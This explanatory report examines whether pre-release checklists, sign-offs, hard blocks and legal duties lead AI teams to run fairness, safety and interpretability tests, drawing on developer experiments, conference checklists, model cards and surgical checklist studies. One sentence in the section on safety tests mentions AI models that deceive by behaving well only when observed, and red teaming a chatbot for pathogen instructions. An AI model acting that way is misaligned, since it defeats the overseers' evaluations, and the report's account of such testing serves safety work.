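# Do pre-release checklists and mandatory review make AI teams test for safety and bias?

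## What a release gate is and what it would mean for one to work

A release gate is a checkpoint where an AI system must meet stated conditions before it can go into use. The conditions usually include tests of how the system treats different groups of people, whether it can do serious harm, and why it produces the outputs it does. Many developers set up gates voluntarily, and a growing number of laws require them to. The hope is that teams that must show test results before release will run tests they would otherwise have skipped. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

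Suppose a company that sells recruiting software has trained a new model to score job applications. Recruiters will open the fifty highest-scoring applications for a post and rarely look further. The model predicts past hiring decisions better than the old one, two large customers are waiting, and the launch is on Monday. A release gate would come between finishing the model and using it on the first real applicant. Fixing a flaw at that stage takes some engineering time and may delay the launch, but one that remains after launch harms applicants, most of whom will never find out. In a California lawsuit over this kind of harm, the plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

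The conditions at a gate are often written as a checklist of items that someone must do or confirm before release. The team would be under very different pressure if the recruiting company built its checklist into the software that publishes models than if it pinned the same list to a wall.

### Three kinds of test

A fairness test measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) describe the basic version, a "disaggregated evaluation", which measures performance separately for each group because an overall figure can hide poor performance for some of them. Suppose the recruiting company tries its model on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters judged qualified, 900 of them under fifty and 100 older. The model rates 810 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones as qualified.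 It is right 87 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy is 90 per cent for the younger applicants and 60 per cent for the older ones.

A safety test measures whether a system can do, or tends to do, serious harm. For example, specialists might spend a week trying to get a general-purpose chatbot to give working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, a kind of deliberate attack called red teaming. Other safety tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for deception, such as behaving well only when the model appears to be under observation. A model that only scores applicants needs little of this testing. It would need much more if the company had built it on a language model that can also send email and edit personnel records.

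An interpretability test examines why a model gives its outputs. The company might take a low-scoring application, remove an eighteen-month gap in employment, change nothing else, and find that the score rises by twenty points. One altered application proves little, but a few hundred with the same pattern would suggest that the model penalises gaps, which counts against parents and people who have been ill. A fairness test could find a difference between groups without identifying that cause. More ambitious interpretability work studies the activity inside the model.

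### Five levels of force

How strongly a requirement binds is a separate choice from what it requires. The table shows one item, "run the fairness test", at five levels.

| Level of force | What the team meets before release | What follows if nobody ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A message or poster that mentions the test | Nothing; the release goes ahead |
| Required written record | A form that someone must complete | Someone must leave a blank, give a reason or write an untruth |
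| Sign-off | A named person or body that must approve | The approver takes responsibility for an untested model, knowingly or not |
| Hard block | Publishing software that needs the test results | The release cannot happen |
| Legal duty with penalties | A law, and an authority or court that can enforce it | The release can happen, but the company risks a penalty |

A reminder is not strictly a gate, because the team can ignore it and still release the model. It helps people who meant to run the test and forgot, but not people who have no time to run it before release. A required record gives the second group slightly more reason to run it, because a colleague can see a year later what they wrote or left out.

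A sign-off is recorded approval by a named person or body that takes responsibility for the release. It resembles authorization in information security, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation and to others. Accepting the risk matters more than the signature because others can later hold a vice-president responsible for approving an untested model, whereas an engineer who skips a test does so privately.

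Patient safety specialists rank remedies in a similar order. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) puts engineering controls that physically prevent an error among its stronger actions, checklists in the middle, and warnings, new policies and training among the weaker ones. It sorts them by how much they rely on memory and vigilance. This reasoning applies only partly to AI teams, because it fits staff who mean to take a step but forget it. A release team may skip a test on purpose, and it would then also have a reason to look for a way around any control that stops it.

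The legal duty comes last in the table because it binds the whole company, including managers who could switch off every internal control. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools is one example. But a law does not physically stop anyone, and Wan and Bolton (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, put laws and regulations in their least restrictive class, together with training, because both work only by changing how people think about a task. A company therefore still has to make the duty part of a team's daily work, and it may choose one of the weaker levels to do so. Hospitals in North Carolina had to do this when the state limited opioid prescriptions, and a doctor might see the same law as a reminder or a form. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, prescribers describe on-screen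 prompts that included links to the legislation, a yes-or-no question about compliance, and warnings that a prescription was over the limit.

### Forcing functions and the hard block

A forcing function is any design that stops a person from continuing until they have done a particular step. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman discusses the idea in *The Design of Everyday Things*. The US health agency AHRQ quotes his definition in *How To Mistake-Proof the Design*: "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening".

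Drivers of automatic cars use a gate every day. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course describes the Audi accidents of the 1980s, in which cars lurched forwards or backwards as drivers shifted out of park. The remedy was an interlock, a forcing function that makes actions happen in the right order. The lever stays in park until the driver presses the foot brake, whether or not the driver remembers the rule or agrees with it.

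The strongest forcing function at a release gate is a hard block, which makes release impossible without the required evidence. The recruiting company could set its publishing software to release a model to customers only when the system holds a file of fairness results for that exact version. The comparison with the car is imperfect because the car's interlock responds to the pedal itself, while the publishing software responds to a file, which can be empty, a copy of last year's, or full of numbers from a test on the wrong people.

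When people skip a step, there is no action to block, so Wan and Bolton look at the actions that follow. If none of those actions is also part of the skipped step, blocking them is enough to prevent the error, and Wan and Bolton prefer this to anything stricter. Here the skipped step is running the fairness test, and the action that follows is releasing the model. On this reasoning, the company should block the release until the team has run the test and let the team do its other work in any order. Forcing every stage of development into a fixed sequence would also ensure that the test is run, but it would restrict the team more.

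A hard block without exceptions reduces resilience, people's capacity to improvise when something happens that the designer did not foresee. Suppose customers discover that the live model leaks applicants' home addresses. Engineers fix it in an hour, but the fairness test takes two weeks, and the block keeps the repaired version off the market until the test is done. Hospital software partly addresses this problem. A soft stop there usually requires only that the user acknowledge an alert, while a hard stop prevents the order from going ahead. But according to the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, users can override some hard stops after a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist or a specialist. A release gate with this kind of override amounts to a sign-off for exceptional cases, and its strength depends on who can override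 it and how often they do.

A blocked launch will look like a failure to the team, and in a sense it is one, but it can prevent a worse one. *How To Mistake-Proof the Design* gives the example of Elisha Otis's elevator brake, which leaves passengers stuck between floors when the cable breaks but keeps them from falling. The chapter also warns that if many different faults stop a process in the same way, staff may not know how to restart it. A gate that reports only "blocked" has this defect because it doesn't tell the team which evidence is missing.

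### From checklist item to release decision

Even a very strong gate can leave the model unchanged. Somebody still has to run the test on the checklist, report the result and fix any problems, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model.

A checklist item does not necessarily lead to a test. A team can answer yes to "Have you considered fairness?" after only discussing the subject in a meeting. A more precise item, such as one requiring results to be compared across age groups, can also fail to produce a test if the company has no record of applicants' ages. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* project is based on a related concern, that practitioners may misuse or ignore a checklist that does not fit their needs.

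Even if the team runs the test, the 60 per cent figure for older applicants may stay in an engineer's notebook, or be averaged into the overall figure of 87 per cent that goes into the report. The team may also try several definitions of "qualified" and report only the one that gives the best result.

A reported gap then needs someone with the time and authority to close it. Teams can easily log it as a known problem and postpone the work to the next quarter. If they do retrain the model to close the gap, they have a new model, and the earlier test results don't apply to it unless they repeat the test.

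Someone then decides whether to release the model. If the sales staff promised a Monday release and the test results arrive on Sunday night, that decision may already have been made. A gate can still be working when a model is released with a known gap, because the person who signs off may have compared it with the old model and found the old one worse. But if every bad result is accepted, the test doesn't affect what gets released.

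The losses at each step multiply. If each of the four links (item to test, test to report, report to repair, repair to decision) holds in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the company deals with a detectable flaw before release in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴). A hard block that guaranteed the test, and did nothing else, would raise this only to about 51 per cent. The percentages are invented, and real links are not independent, since a manager who cares about the results will probably strengthen all of them at once. Still, a gate that enforces only the first link is likely to lose much of its benefit at the later ones.

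### Coverage, fidelity and harm

Coverage is the share of releases for which somebody ran a required test. Fidelity is how fully and carefully people carried out a required step, rather than just recording it as done. Both terms have been used in evaluating health and social programmes. In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) define fidelity as the degree to which staff deliver a programme as its designers intended, and they treat coverage as one part of it, alongside content, frequency and duration. Keeping coverage separate is useful for release gates because a company that tests every release may still test badly, and one that tests only a few may test those well. Content then means testing the right groups and the right outcome, and frequency means testing every version, not only the first. Duration matters most in red teaming,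 a label that can be applied to either two hours or two weeks of attack.

The recruiting company makes 40 releases a year. Before it had a gate, it tested ten of them for fairness. A year after the gate is introduced, all 40 have a completed form with the fairness box ticked, and a manager reports full compliance. An auditor asks for the test results and finds them for 18 releases. Coverage has risen from 25 to 45 per cent, which is a real gain but far below what the manager reported. Perhaps six of those 18 tests examined the version that went to customers and split the results by age.

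The number 40 needs checking too. If minor updates do not count as releases, a team can ship a large change as a string of minor ones, and coverage will look high while untested changes reach applicants. The gate also may not have caused all eight of the extra tests, since some teams might have started testing anyway after reading about a lawsuit.

Organisational researchers call the gap between forms and tests policy–practice decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means–ends decoupling is more common and does more damage. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation does what its policy requires, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They expect such organisations to grow more complex, reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their core goals. The recruiting company could have this problem even if it tested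 every release carefully. Suppose its fairness test compares average scores by age and the averages match, but recruiters open only the top fifty applications and older applicants cluster just below that cutoff. Every release would pass the test, and older applicants would still lose interviews.

A fall in harm is therefore much harder to establish than a rise in testing. If the company's gate seems to make no difference to older applicants, either the required test was the wrong one or the teams never ran it properly. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which without having measured fidelity. The company needs a better test in the first case and better enforcement in the second. Counting blocked releases doesn't show whether the gate works either. A gate that has stopped nothing all year may be a formality, or the teams may have started testing early and fixing what they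 found because they knew they would have to show the results.

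## Whether a reminder or a form is enough: experiments with developers and researchers

Reminders and required written records take little effort to introduce, so a company that wants more testing will probably try them first. Researchers have studied both with engineers, students and people who write scientific papers. Reminders and forms seem to change what people write, and perhaps what they notice. It is much less clear whether they lead anyone to run an extra test, because the studies measured model accuracy, answers to hypothetical questions, spoken remarks or the contents of documents. The studies covered fairness, general ethics and the reporting of research, but not tests for dangerous capabilities or interpretability. Deng and colleagues also found that controlled experiments are scarce.

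### What a reminder about bias did

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine-learning engineers a task much like the recruiting company's. Each built a model to predict a person's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose standardised test scores the researchers already knew. This produced 8.2 million predictions to check. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, though 31 per cent of the bootcamp group had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years' experience.

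The trial randomly assigned engineers to four groups, three of which received flawed training data. In the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this data a "dataset of convenience", a sample skewed towards people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased it against women.

| Group | Training data | Extra material | Result |
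|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Flawed | None | Baseline for the other groups |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less biased predictions |
| Reminder | Flawed | A simple, non-technical warning about bias | More accurate predictions, mostly because the errors were less scattered |
| Reminder and guidance | Flawed | The warning, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper; most did not follow it and did worse than the reminder group |

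The reminder on its own made the models more accurate, but it did so mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. The difference is easiest to see in mean squared error, a common measure of how wrong a set of predictions is, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average error, and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose a model underrates women by 10 points on average, and its errors for women have a standard deviation of 20 points. Its mean squared error for them is 10² + 20², or 500. A reminder prompts the engineer to work more carefully, and the standard deviation falls to 15. The mean squared error is now 10² + 15², or 325, which is 35 per cent lower, but the model still underrates women by 10 points on average.

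Those figures are invented, and the published summary of the experiment gives the direction of the reminder's effect but not its size. Still, judging a reminder by overall performance could be misleading. The recruiting company could send its engineers a message about bias, see accuracy go up, and conclude that the message had worked, even though older applicants were no better off.

More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. The engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but they may have been more able to begin with, since nobody can assign understanding at random. Most of the group did not follow the advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had seen only the reminder. A company that attaches a methods guide to the checklist item "check for bias" may therefore get worse models from teams that lack the time or skill to apply the guide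 properly.

Cowgill and colleagues attribute the biased predictions mainly to biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from a change in engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data worked more hours and responded more to incentives, which the researchers varied separately by changing the accuracy that students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. An hour of work achieves more with better data. If the same holds inside companies, pressure to test will achieve less where a team lacks the means to test well. A recruiting company with few older applicants in its records might gain more from collecting data on older applicants than from threatening its engineers with a penalty.

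The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased models. But two men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's.

Conditions in this trial favored the reminder more than those at most companies would. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua explain that grades and bonuses depended on accuracy across a representative population, so engineers were rewarded for correcting for the missing women. At the recruiting company, engineers would probably check a new model against past applicants, who come from the same skewed pool as the training data, so correcting the skew could make the model look worse. The trial's registered outcome was also accuracy, which can improve even if the engineer never compares the model's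 errors for men and women, the fairness test that a release gate would require.

### Codes, datasheets and model cards in short experiments

A professional code of ethics is in effect a long reminder. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, on 63 students and 105 working developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 awkward situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software lowered a car's emissions only during official inspections. The researchers told a random half of the participants, roughly, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code, then showed them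 the code.

The answers of those who saw the code and those who did not did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. Excluding the few students who had probably not read the code properly did not change this. But the comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a vaguer reminder rather than with no reminder. The samples were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a situation about collecting users' data, 15 of the 29 students who saw the code picked one option, against 12 of the 34 who did not, and even that gap of 16 percentage points was not statistically significant. Some of the other situations left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students would have copied company data to a personal drive to work at home.

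Knowing about a real scandal may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. Nineteen students mentioned afterwards that they had recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. Students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may be more cautious to begin with. Still, it would be easy to test whether putting a short account of a past failure next to a checklist item helps.

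A document about the specific dataset being used worked better than general principles. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. She asked 23 engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a face-recognition system to help a chain of jewellery shops identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". The sample of 171 photographs was skewed towards men (about 71 per cent) and people who appeared to be white (about 89 per cent). Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

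Seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur in about 22 per cent of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

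The interviews afterwards may be more relevant to checklists. By the time Boyd had asked directly about ethical or legal issues, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one. The other engineer had received a datasheet but never opened it. Most could evidently see a problem once somebody raised the subject, so a plain question on a form may be enough to get engineers to name one. But Boyd warns that people asked the same question at every meeting or on every form could eventually answer "no" out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals instead.

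Not everyone who identified a problem came up with a sensible remedy. Four participants, all of whom had the datasheet, considered replacing the photographs with a different set. One participant without it looked for a way to darken the skin of the people already in the photographs, and planned to automate the process. Another considered the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ too. A checklist that asked only "Have you identified any ethical issues?" would have shown little difference between these participants.

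Boyd had written the datasheet herself, and it openly disclosed that the photographs were mostly of white men. At a release gate, by contrast, the team that wants to launch usually fills in the form. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied people who write this kind of documentation for their own models. They focused on the model card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and limits, which developers of large general models often call a system card. They built a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the code as an engineer works, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections when the engineer exports the card. The engineer can ignore the warning, so the tool is still only a reminder.

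Sixteen people then completed two tasks of about 20 minutes each, half of them with the tool. Three of the eight who used it added something about ethics to the card, and none of the other eight did. Those three noted, for example, that the model used race and ethnicity, or discussed its effect on particular groups. By the same calculation as before, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. Each participant started from a card with three planted errors. Participants with the tool corrected nine of their 24 errors, and those without it corrected ten of 24.

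Bhat and colleagues say a laboratory is a poor place to study nudges, because they had to tell both groups about model cards at the start. The laboratory also removes most of what makes testing unpopular. An engineer at the recruiting company who raises a problem on Friday may delay Monday's launch and disappoint two large customers, while a study participant loses nothing by raising one. A prompt that works in the laboratory could therefore fail at the company. A form may also work better over several years, as people learn its questions and prepare for them, but a session of an hour or less can't show whether it does.

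### Required forms at research conferences

Submitting a paper to a conference is closer to a product launch, because authors face a fixed deadline, want their paper accepted, and often have to complete a form before it can be.

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a programme to make published experiments easier to repeat. The organisers expected authors to share their code but did not strictly require it. They did require every author to complete a checklist, based largely on the journal *Nature*'s checklist for the life sciences, and they invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code at the final deadline rose from under 50 per cent in 2018 to 74.4 per cent in 2019, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020).

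The checklist probably accounts for only part of the increase. All three measures ran at once, and code sharing was becoming more common anyway. At ICML, another large machine-learning conference, code sharing reached 67 per cent in 2019, a year before the conference adopted a version of the checklist. ICML did this by encouraging authors to share code and telling them that its availability would count in the decision. Sharing code also takes some effort but needn't involve new experiments, since authors have already written code to get their results. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the research improved.

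Error bars, which show how much a result varies, would have been a harder test, because an author who has run an experiment only once may need to run it several more times to calculate them. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors said they had defined their measures clearly in 87 per cent of submissions, but marked error bars as "not applicable" in 36 per cent. Some of those papers were theoretical and had no experiments, but authors listed theory as the main subject of only about 9 per cent of submissions. "Not applicable" is a tempting answer when an item requires extra work, and it looks more respectable than "no".

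A ticked box was not always reliable, even for something as easy to check as whether code was supplied. About 40 per cent of authors reported that they had supplied code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 per cent of those papers. Some of the remaining authors may still have supplied it, because reviewers can overlook a link or a file. Reviewers noted that code was available in 5,298 cases and looked at it in 2,255. A company that relies on a colleague to confirm that a fairness report exists can expect similar lapses unless the colleague has to open the report.

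*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined a much larger set of answers, 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with software that handles human language. Researchers had to state whether their papers included certain details, such as a model's running time or its number of parameters (the values set during training), but they did not have to include those details. On eight of ten items, accepted papers did better than 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because other researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, whereas the later figures rely on what researchers claimed about their own work. After that first rise, reporting hardly changed over the year that the data cover.

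Most of the gain could have come from authors writing down what they already knew, like the number of parameters. Summary statistics, such as the average and spread of results over several runs, may require further experiments. Papers reported these more often after the checklist arrived, which hints at some new work. But fewer than half of the answers to the summary statistics item were "yes", and the answers depended heavily on its wording. When the organisers of one conference replaced a demanding version with a looser one, the share of "yes" answers changed by 27 percentage points. A company that rewrote a fairness item halfway through the year could easily mistake such a shift for a change in testing.

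Some authors seem to have filled in the form just to get past it. Depending on the conference, between 4.5 and 7.3 per cent of submissions answered "yes" to every item. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the acceptance rates for these all-"yes" submissions were 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these answers did not match the papers, and note that giving the same answer to every item is about the closest an author could come to skipping a compulsory form.

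Answering "no" on the checklist often did not prevent a paper from being accepted. Researchers admitted that for 650 papers they had collected new data without describing how. When a paper included neither the new data nor a description of its collection, reviewers had very little basis for judging that part of the work. The conferences still accepted 28.9 per cent of such papers, compared with 39.4 per cent of papers overall. The checklist exposed the missing information, but nobody had made supplying it a condition of acceptance. At the recruiting company, a required record would fail in the same way if the team could write "fairness test not run" and still release the model.

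In 2020 NeurIPS also tried a free-text form, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact that covered good and bad consequences for society. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90 per cent of the papers included one, although authors could instead declare the subject not applicable. Even among theoretical papers, where opting out was easiest to justify, three-quarters included a statement. This is impressive coverage for a requirement in its first year, with little guidance.

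Authors varied enormously in how carefully they followed the rule. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. The average was 169 words. Authors used words such as "positive" more often than words such as "negative", which is a crude measure but fits their incentive to play down harm in papers they want accepted. Ashurst and colleagues also found some thoughtful and thorough statements. But the rule did not require authors to measure anything, so they could comply fully by reflecting for ten minutes. In 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a question on the checklist about negative impacts.

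### How many model cards contain a measurement

Model cards are the nearest public equivalent to the forms that a release gate would produce. The researchers who proposed them in 2019 wanted developers to publish results for different groups of people, in effect the results of a fairness test. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues read the documentation of 132 models, of which 102 had documentation labelled a model card and 30 had ordinary documentation for comparison. Thirty-five per cent of the documents discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10 per cent (at most 13 models) supported the discussion with a concrete measurement.

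This count includes only published results. Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow links, and 45 of the documents pointed to an academic paper without summarising it, so some developers may have reported a fairness test elsewhere. Others may have run one without publishing the results. But the researchers checked only whether a measurement was present, so one weak figure would have counted. Their sample also predates the current generation of general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of what frontier developers publish now.

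The weakest results came from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. It promoted model cards with training materials, instructions and a "Model Card" label on every model's page, but it did not check what developers wrote. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample mentioned ethics or bias, and on average the cards were no more informative than documentation elsewhere that did not follow the format. Cards from companies, and from developers who had chosen to use the format, contained more information. Bhat and colleagues think that explicit requirements or personal motivation might explain the difference, though their data can't separate the two.

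Two model cards from the software company Salesforce show how much discussions of ethics can vary. The ethics section of one describes only an attempt to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". The other, for the language model CTRL, reports that outside organisations evaluated the model before its release and explains what the developers did to limit misuse. Both would satisfy a checklist item that requires only that the card discuss ethics.

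## Surgery and intensive care: large early gains and mixed later results

Hospitals have tested checklists on a far larger scale than AI companies have, and they can judge the results by counting deaths and infections instead of reading what people wrote on a form. Early studies reported large gains, but several later ones did not, and specialists disagree about why. Most of this research compares patients treated before hospitals introduced a checklist with patients treated afterwards, and randomised trials are rare.

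### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The operating team stops three times to go through it aloud (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*).

At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, at least the nurse and the anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body. They also check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working, and they establish whether the patient has allergies, a difficult airway or a risk of heavy bleeding. At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise their concerns, and the team confirms that any antibiotics were given within the past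 hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, the nurse reads out the needle and sponge counts, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

The checklist could help by catching omissions, such as a forgotten antibiotic, in time to correct them. It also prompts staff to talk to each other, and a nurse who has already spoken once may be more willing to mention a missing sponge. It can also expose a badly arranged process. Three of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 per cent.

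The checklist may have worked in different ways at different hospitals. At one hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications there still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, so if the checklist was responsible, it must have worked through something else, perhaps the conversation it prompted. At a hospital in a poorer country, no patient received all six steps in either period, but correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent.

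### Surgical results in four places

Haynes and colleagues collected their data in 2007 and 2008 at hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector. The researchers also visited every site and supplied a training video.

Ontario's reporting rule came closer to what a legal requirement for AI might produce. From July 2010, the Canadian province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. As a release gate, this rule would count as a required written record, because an operation could go ahead without the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

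In Norway, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals began with three months of ordinary care, then adopted the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart. During the rollout some specialties have the checklist and others don't, which helps researchers separate its effect from changes that affect everyone, such as a new hospital policy. The design suits an intervention that staff would think it wrong to withhold permanently, and a company could introduce a release gate team by team in the same way.

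*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares deaths at South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary surgical checklist programme with deaths at other hospitals in the state.

| Place | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities worldwide | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 11.0% before, 7.0% after |
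| Ontario | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Norway | 2,212 operations before, 3,083 after | 1.6% before, 1.0% after (not significant) | 19.9% before, 12.4% after |
| South Carolina | 14 hospitals in the programme, 44 others | 3.38% in 2010, 2.84% in 2013; others 3.5% and 3.71% | Not the subject of the study |

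The levels differ mainly because the rows cover different kinds of patients. For example, about 60 per cent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, while the South Carolina figures cover only inpatients. The changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

The halving of deaths in the eight-city study is based on small numbers, roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent. That difference could easily be chance, although the fall in complications there was clear. The study also had no comparison hospitals. Haynes and colleagues kept it to less than a year so that any general improvement in surgery would have little time to affect the result.

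The Norwegian trial is better protected against that problem, but it randomised only five specialties, which is very few. Orthopaedic operations made up 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the checklist. Their headline figure of 11.5 per cent covers only operations in which the team completed all three pauses. The 12.4 per cent in the table is fairer because it also includes operations where staff skipped some or all of the list.

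Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues later looked for the cause of the improvement in three of the specialties, in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019). The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent, and surgical infections fell by half, from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. Antibiotics can't account for most of that fall. In the researchers' analysis, giving them on time roughly halved the odds of infection, so giving them on time to nine more patients in every hundred would cut infections by only about 5 per cent. The rest may have come from unmeasured steps, better teamwork, or remaining differences between the patients. The original trial team had found no improvement in the hospitals' safety culture, although staff felt better able to handle complex situations when they used the checklist.

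In South Carolina, Mathias (2017) reports a 22 per cent fall in deaths compared with hospitals outside the programme. Deaths fell by 16 per cent at the 14 hospitals in the programme, and the rest of the difference comes from a rise in deaths at the others. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Death rate drops at 14 SC hospitals*, the two groups had shown no difference in trend before the programme, which makes it less likely that the 14 were already improving faster. But the programme was open to every hospital in the state, according to Becker's ASC Review's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*, and these 14 chose to join. Managers willing to complete its twelve steps were probably working on safety in other ways too.

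### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often put a thin tube called a catheter into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, tried to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. They focused on five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed.

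The checklist was only one part of the project, though people often describe the whole project as a checklist. Staff enforced it by stopping colleagues who skipped a step, except in an emergency. A doctor and a nurse led each unit's team, received coaching and joined a conference call every other week. Units assembled carts with all the necessary supplies and received regular figures on their own infections. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals kept it in their catheter carts.

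Infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day is one catheter-day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After statistical adjustment, the fall was 66 per cent. Pronovost and colleagues also report that the median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The drop to zero is less dramatic because a typical unit recorded only about 500 catheter-days in a quarter, so even at the later average rate it would average fewer than one infection.

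Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project, although the results were similar among units that reported throughout. Nobody watched staff insert catheters, so the researchers could not tell how often staff followed the five practices or which part of the programme mattered most. Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni (2010) found in a follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, that the lower rates lasted.

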